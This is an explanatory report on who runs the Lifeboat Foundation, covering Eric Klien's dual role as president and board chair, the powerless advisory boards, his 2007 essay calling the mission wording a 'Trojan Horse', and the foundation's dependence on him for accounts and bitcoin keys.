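Most of the evidence suggests that Eric Klien decides what the Lifeboat Foundation does. He runs it day to day as president and also chairs the board of directors, whose job is to supervise the president. More than 3,000 people sit on the advisory boards, but no public source shows that they have a vote in running the organisation.

Klien's biography, on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* pages, dates the founding to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. Klien has worked on the foundation full-time since October 2005, after selling a web hosting company. Klien's earlier venture, the Atlantis Project of 1993, aimed to build an independent floating city in the Caribbean. The biography says Klien believes in "delegating to good people", but there is little public information about what Klien has delegated or to whom.

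Even the foundation's general mail seems to reach Klien. The foundation has published several emails addressed to "Lifeboat Foundation Administration", and two of them, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006 and the astronomer Jill Tarter in December 2019, begin "Eric". But a founder might want to answer famous people personally, so someone else may have handled the ordinary mail.

### The directors

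The latest known list of directors, from May 2020, names Klien, Carl Martinez, Philippe van Nedervelde, Chris K. Haley and Sergio Tarrero. The board may have changed since then.

| Role | Who holds it | Power in law |
|---|---|---|
| President | Klien | Runs daily affairs and answers to the directors |
| Board of directors | Five people in May 2020, with Klien as chair | Governs the foundation and is legally responsible for it |
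| Advisory boards | More than 3,000 people | None, unless the bylaws grant some |
| Paying members | Number unknown | None, unless the bylaws grant some |

American state law gives the directors of a nonprofit corporation the final say over its money, officers and plans. They owe the corporation a duty of care, which means being as attentive as a sensible person would be: reading the accounts, asking questions and making sure that someone files the tax returns. They also owe it a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. For example, the other directors should have set Klien's pay with Klien out of the room. If directors neglect these duties, the state attorney general can sue them, but donors and advisers usually can't.

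An adviser has no such duties because the law doesn't define the role. The foundation can create, enlarge or abolish an advisory board as it likes. Its bylaws, the corporation's internal rules, could give advisers power, for instance by letting them elect the directors. The bylaws could also give power to people who pay membership fees, but many charities sell memberships that carry no vote. If nobody else can vote, the directors choose their own successors, as at The Ocean Foundation, a marine conservation charity.

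The Lifeboat Foundation does not appear to have published its bylaws or named the state where it incorporated. Its address suggests Nevada, though a nonprofit can incorporate in one state and work in another. The Nevada Revised Statutes (*Nevada Chapter 82 Nonprofit Corporations*) require a nonprofit's articles of incorporation to give its name and purposes. Nevada nonprofits must also list their officers and directors with the state every year, so the state's business register would be the obvious place to look for the current board.

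The foundation's tax filings should also show who sat on its board from 2007 to 2011, because Form 990-EZ lists officers and directors. The foundation must also show its application for tax exemption to anyone who asks. If it used the full application in 2024, it had to attach its articles and any bylaws. If it used the short one, Form 1023-EZ, it attached nothing, but it had to name its directors and confirm that its assets were worth no more than $250,000. That limit would include any bitcoin it held at the time.

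Some of the directors have had other roles under the president. Another of the foundation's *Advisory Board* pages lists van Nedervelde as International Spokesperson and "Director, Informational Transparency Division", and the foundation describes Tarrero as its International Director of Audiovisual Communications. "Director" in these titles is a job title, so a person can hold one without governing the foundation. The website also lists the biographies of Klien, van Nedervelde and Tarrero under the heading "Advisory Board", which adds to the confusion.

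It is awkward to supervise someone who also gives you your tasks, even if the work is unpaid. The Ocean Foundation says that over 90% of its directors have no financial relationship with it, and that independent outsiders make up 66% of American boards. The Lifeboat Foundation could still do well by that standard, which covers only financial ties. Klien has drawn pay, but if the other four directors never did, 80% of its directors were independent by that standard in 2020.

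How the Lifeboat Foundation's board works in practice is unknown. The *Board of Directors* page of the Planetary Society, a much larger space nonprofit, explains that the society's directors elect one another every year and normally meet twice a year. A similar description from the Lifeboat Foundation would help a great deal, because a board that met regularly should have noticed that three years of tax returns were missing.

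### From invitation to listing

Klien personally sent at least one of the early invitations to join the advisory boards. In October 2005, the month he went full-time, he emailed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to offer him a place on the scientific advisory board. Aaronson published a polite refusal in *Missing the boat* (2005).

Aaronson distrusted predictions about specific future technologies, especially those that a science fiction writer would come up with, and saw only a small risk that self-replicating nanobots would turn the planet into "gray goo". Aaronson also doubted that anyone could tell whether precautions against such unlikely dangers would help. For example, a space ark might alert hostile aliens to our existence, and a ban on gray goo might deprive humanity of its only weapon against them. Climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation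 all seemed more pressing to Aaronson.

Aaronson mentions no interview, duties or term of office in his reply. He was "surprised" to be considered, so Klien probably made the offer without discussing it with him first. Klien's email, which Aaronson did not publish, may have explained more. Aaronson had three serious objections to the foundation's priorities and would have been a useful critic. But people with such objections have little reason to join, which suggests how the boards end up with members who broadly agree with the foundation.

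People who accept an invitation to join an advisory board are listed on the website, and their employers sometimes announce the appointment. The University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* reported that the foundation had invited Munthe, a philosophy professor, as an expert on ethics. Elon University's *Janna Anderson named to Lifeboat Foundation advisory board* announced Anderson's place on the board for futurists. These notices cost the foundation nothing and connect its name to a university's.

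The foundation announced its 500th adviser in January 2008 and its 1,500th in August 2011, an average of more than five new advisers a week. One person could send that many invitations, but could hardly direct the work of everyone who accepted. Over the same period, the number of sub-boards, which group the advisers by subject, rose from 27 to 38. Few of the new advisers started programmes, as the number of programmes rose only from 24 to 26.

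The foundation counts five Nobel laureates among its advisers, including the economists Daniel Kahneman and Clive Granger, who have both died. It lists them on an "Advisory Memorial Board".

### What advisers do

The foundation has claimed that its advisers do much more than lend their names. In the release about its 1,500th adviser, the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) argued that most advisory boards are too small to do more than advise, while its own "provides action as well as words". It said its advisers had developed programmes, written reports, donated money, made videos, organised events, joined the staff, and commented on everything from web design to grant proposals.

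The Lifeboat Foundation credits its LifePreserver programme, a guide to research on ageing, to its scientific advisers, including María Blasco, Steve Hill and Elena Milova. The clearest known case of advisers making a decision is their judging of the 2013 science fiction prize, although it involved only $1,000. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation signs 500th member of scientific advisory board* (2008) reported that the foundation had set aside money for a study of gray goo by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas.

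Other programmes look neglected. In January 2026 the foundation's home page described twelve current programmes and named authors for only one, LifePreserver, though the longer pages may credit more people. The summary of the asteroid programme covers the history of asteroid searches only up to 2005.

Critics thought the foundation did very little. Sonia Arrison, who was herself an adviser, called it "basically a Website". A harsher article, apparently by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, circulated on an online forum in 2011. It described a discussion list where a few people occasionally argued and boards where, as far as the writer could see, nothing happened. In the writer's view, the foundation was good only at raising money and giving Klien a high profile. A forum commenter suggested that it could keep going without anyone doing much, because joining a board requires nothing of an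 adviser, and each well-known name attracts donations and makes the next person more likely to accept.

Activity on the advisers' general mailing list mostly supports the critics, at least for recent years. Klien set up the list so that members of all the boards could talk to each other, and by December 2025 it held 40 threads. The latest 30 go back to July 2019, fewer than five a year for more than 3,000 people. Of those 30, one adviser, Victor Motti, started 11, and 16 got no reply on the list. Most were announcements of a webinar, book, conference or article. In February 2023 someone asked whether any "sizable constituencies" in the foundation saw the benefit of thinking about strategies for human survival, and nobody answered.

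A few threads did turn into conversations, including one about a panel on AI and evolution, which reached 22 messages, and one about films on AI, which reached 15. Many of the sub-boards also have their own lists, where there may be more discussion. In 2013 SourceWatch, a wiki about public relations and lobbying, copied the description of one such board, whose task was to discuss the scientific and ethical questions about how conditions on Earth affect other species. But none of the 30 subject lines on the general list mentions the foundation's budget, its directors or its own bitcoin, topics one would expect if advisers helped to run it.

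Advisers can also suggest ideas for the Lifeboat Foundation's programmes on a private mailing list, which they share with higher-paying members. All advisers, including Nobel laureates, have the same standing on the list as these members, and the invitation to join doesn't mention votes. In 2013 the foundation asked for ideas on how to spend its bitcoin fund, but there is no sign that the people who responded had a say in the choice.

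One adviser's complaint shows how little power advisers have. In March 2015 Harry Bentham, a member of the futurist board, objected on the website Beliefnet to the presence of Pamela Geller, an American blogger known for campaigning against Islam. Bentham wrote of perhaps having to ask Klien to remove Geller, and did not mention the directors, a vote or a complaints procedure, though there may have been a procedure that Bentham didn't know about. Bentham found the foundation useful "to a limited extent", mainly for meeting people, and thought it had produced no useful research.

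Advisory boards that do little are common and not improper. The Moon Society, which promotes lunar settlement, says plainly that its advisers do not meet or function as a group. The Lifeboat Foundation invites more criticism because it describes its boards as a "world-class think tank".

### The 2007 essay

The strongest evidence about who set the foundation's aims is an August 2007 essay by Klien on Geller's blog. Klien argued that science had become a religion, that this religion would soon be able to kill everyone, and that no alien civilisation had survived it. He proposed building self-sustaining colonies, in space and elsewhere, so that at least some people would live.

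Klien then explained how to pay for the colonies. The foundation's mission statement begins with a commitment to "encouraging scientific advancements", and Klien called this wording a "Trojan Horse". The aim was to present the foundation's goals in language that believers in science would like, and so gather enough resources for the colonies.

A forum commenter in 2011 questioned whether the passage was genuine, pointing to a 2007 article on Geller's blog in which Klien discussed the "Religion of Science" without mentioning a Trojan horse. This is weak evidence of tampering, since Klien could have written two versions, and the usual source for the passage is a copy archived in January 2008.

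A 2006 online encyclopedia article also fits Klien's account. It describes the foundation's mission in almost the same words as the later statement but lacks the phrase about encouraging science. The article's editors could have cut the phrase themselves, but if they copied the mission as it then stood, someone added the phrase between 2006 and August 2007.

In the essay, Klien presents the strategy as his alone ("I have developed Lifeboat Foundation") and doesn't mention the directors or the advisers. Founders often talk this way, so the board may still have approved the wording. But the essay suggests that advisers were recruited to a plan Klien had already made. In their notices, Gothenburg and Elon universities both passed on to readers the phrase about encouraging science that Klien had described as a disguise.

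The foundation has always advertised its space colonies, so any adviser who read its website before joining would have known about them. But its mission statement disguised the president's view that science was a dangerous religion. The statement still opens with the same phrase, though Klien's views may have changed since 2007.

### Relying on one person

The forum commenter who read the foundation's tax returns tentatively suggested that Klien had lost the post of chief executive. The commenter had not yet seen the 2010 return, which still lists Klien as president, as does the current biography. Someone else may have held the title of chief executive for a while, but there is no good evidence that Klien ever stopped running the foundation.

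Klien seems to want help. In January 2026 the foundation advertised on its home page for an "HQ Supervisor", whom the president would train near Austin, Texas. The duties range from financial paperwork to cleaning the headquarters. The listed requirements include "follow through" and a strong interest in "Safeguarding Humanity", but not bookkeeping experience.

A reliable assistant could prevent another run of missed tax filings. The post would improve oversight less, because the supervisor would depend on Klien for training and, presumably, the job. Charities usually guard against error and theft by not letting the person who approves a payment also record it or check the bank statement. In a very small charity, a director from outside the office can do the checking. The foundation could do this without hiring anyone by giving one of its other directors direct access to its bank and cryptocurrency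 accounts.

If Klien died or became too ill to work, the foundation would still legally exist, and the remaining directors could appoint a new president. In practice, that person's ability to take over would depend on whether Klien had written down and shared the passwords, the accounts, the donors' details, and the personal contacts the advisory boards rely on.

Any bitcoin the foundation still holds would be its hardest asset to recover. Only someone with an address's private key can spend its coins, and no bank or court can issue a replacement key. If Klien alone has the keys and leaves no copy, the coins will be lost. Bitcoin allows an owner to set up an address with three keys, any two of which can authorise a payment. If three directors each held one key, Klien could not spend the money alone, and the other two could still spend it if Klien were gone. The foundation has not said who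 holds its keys.
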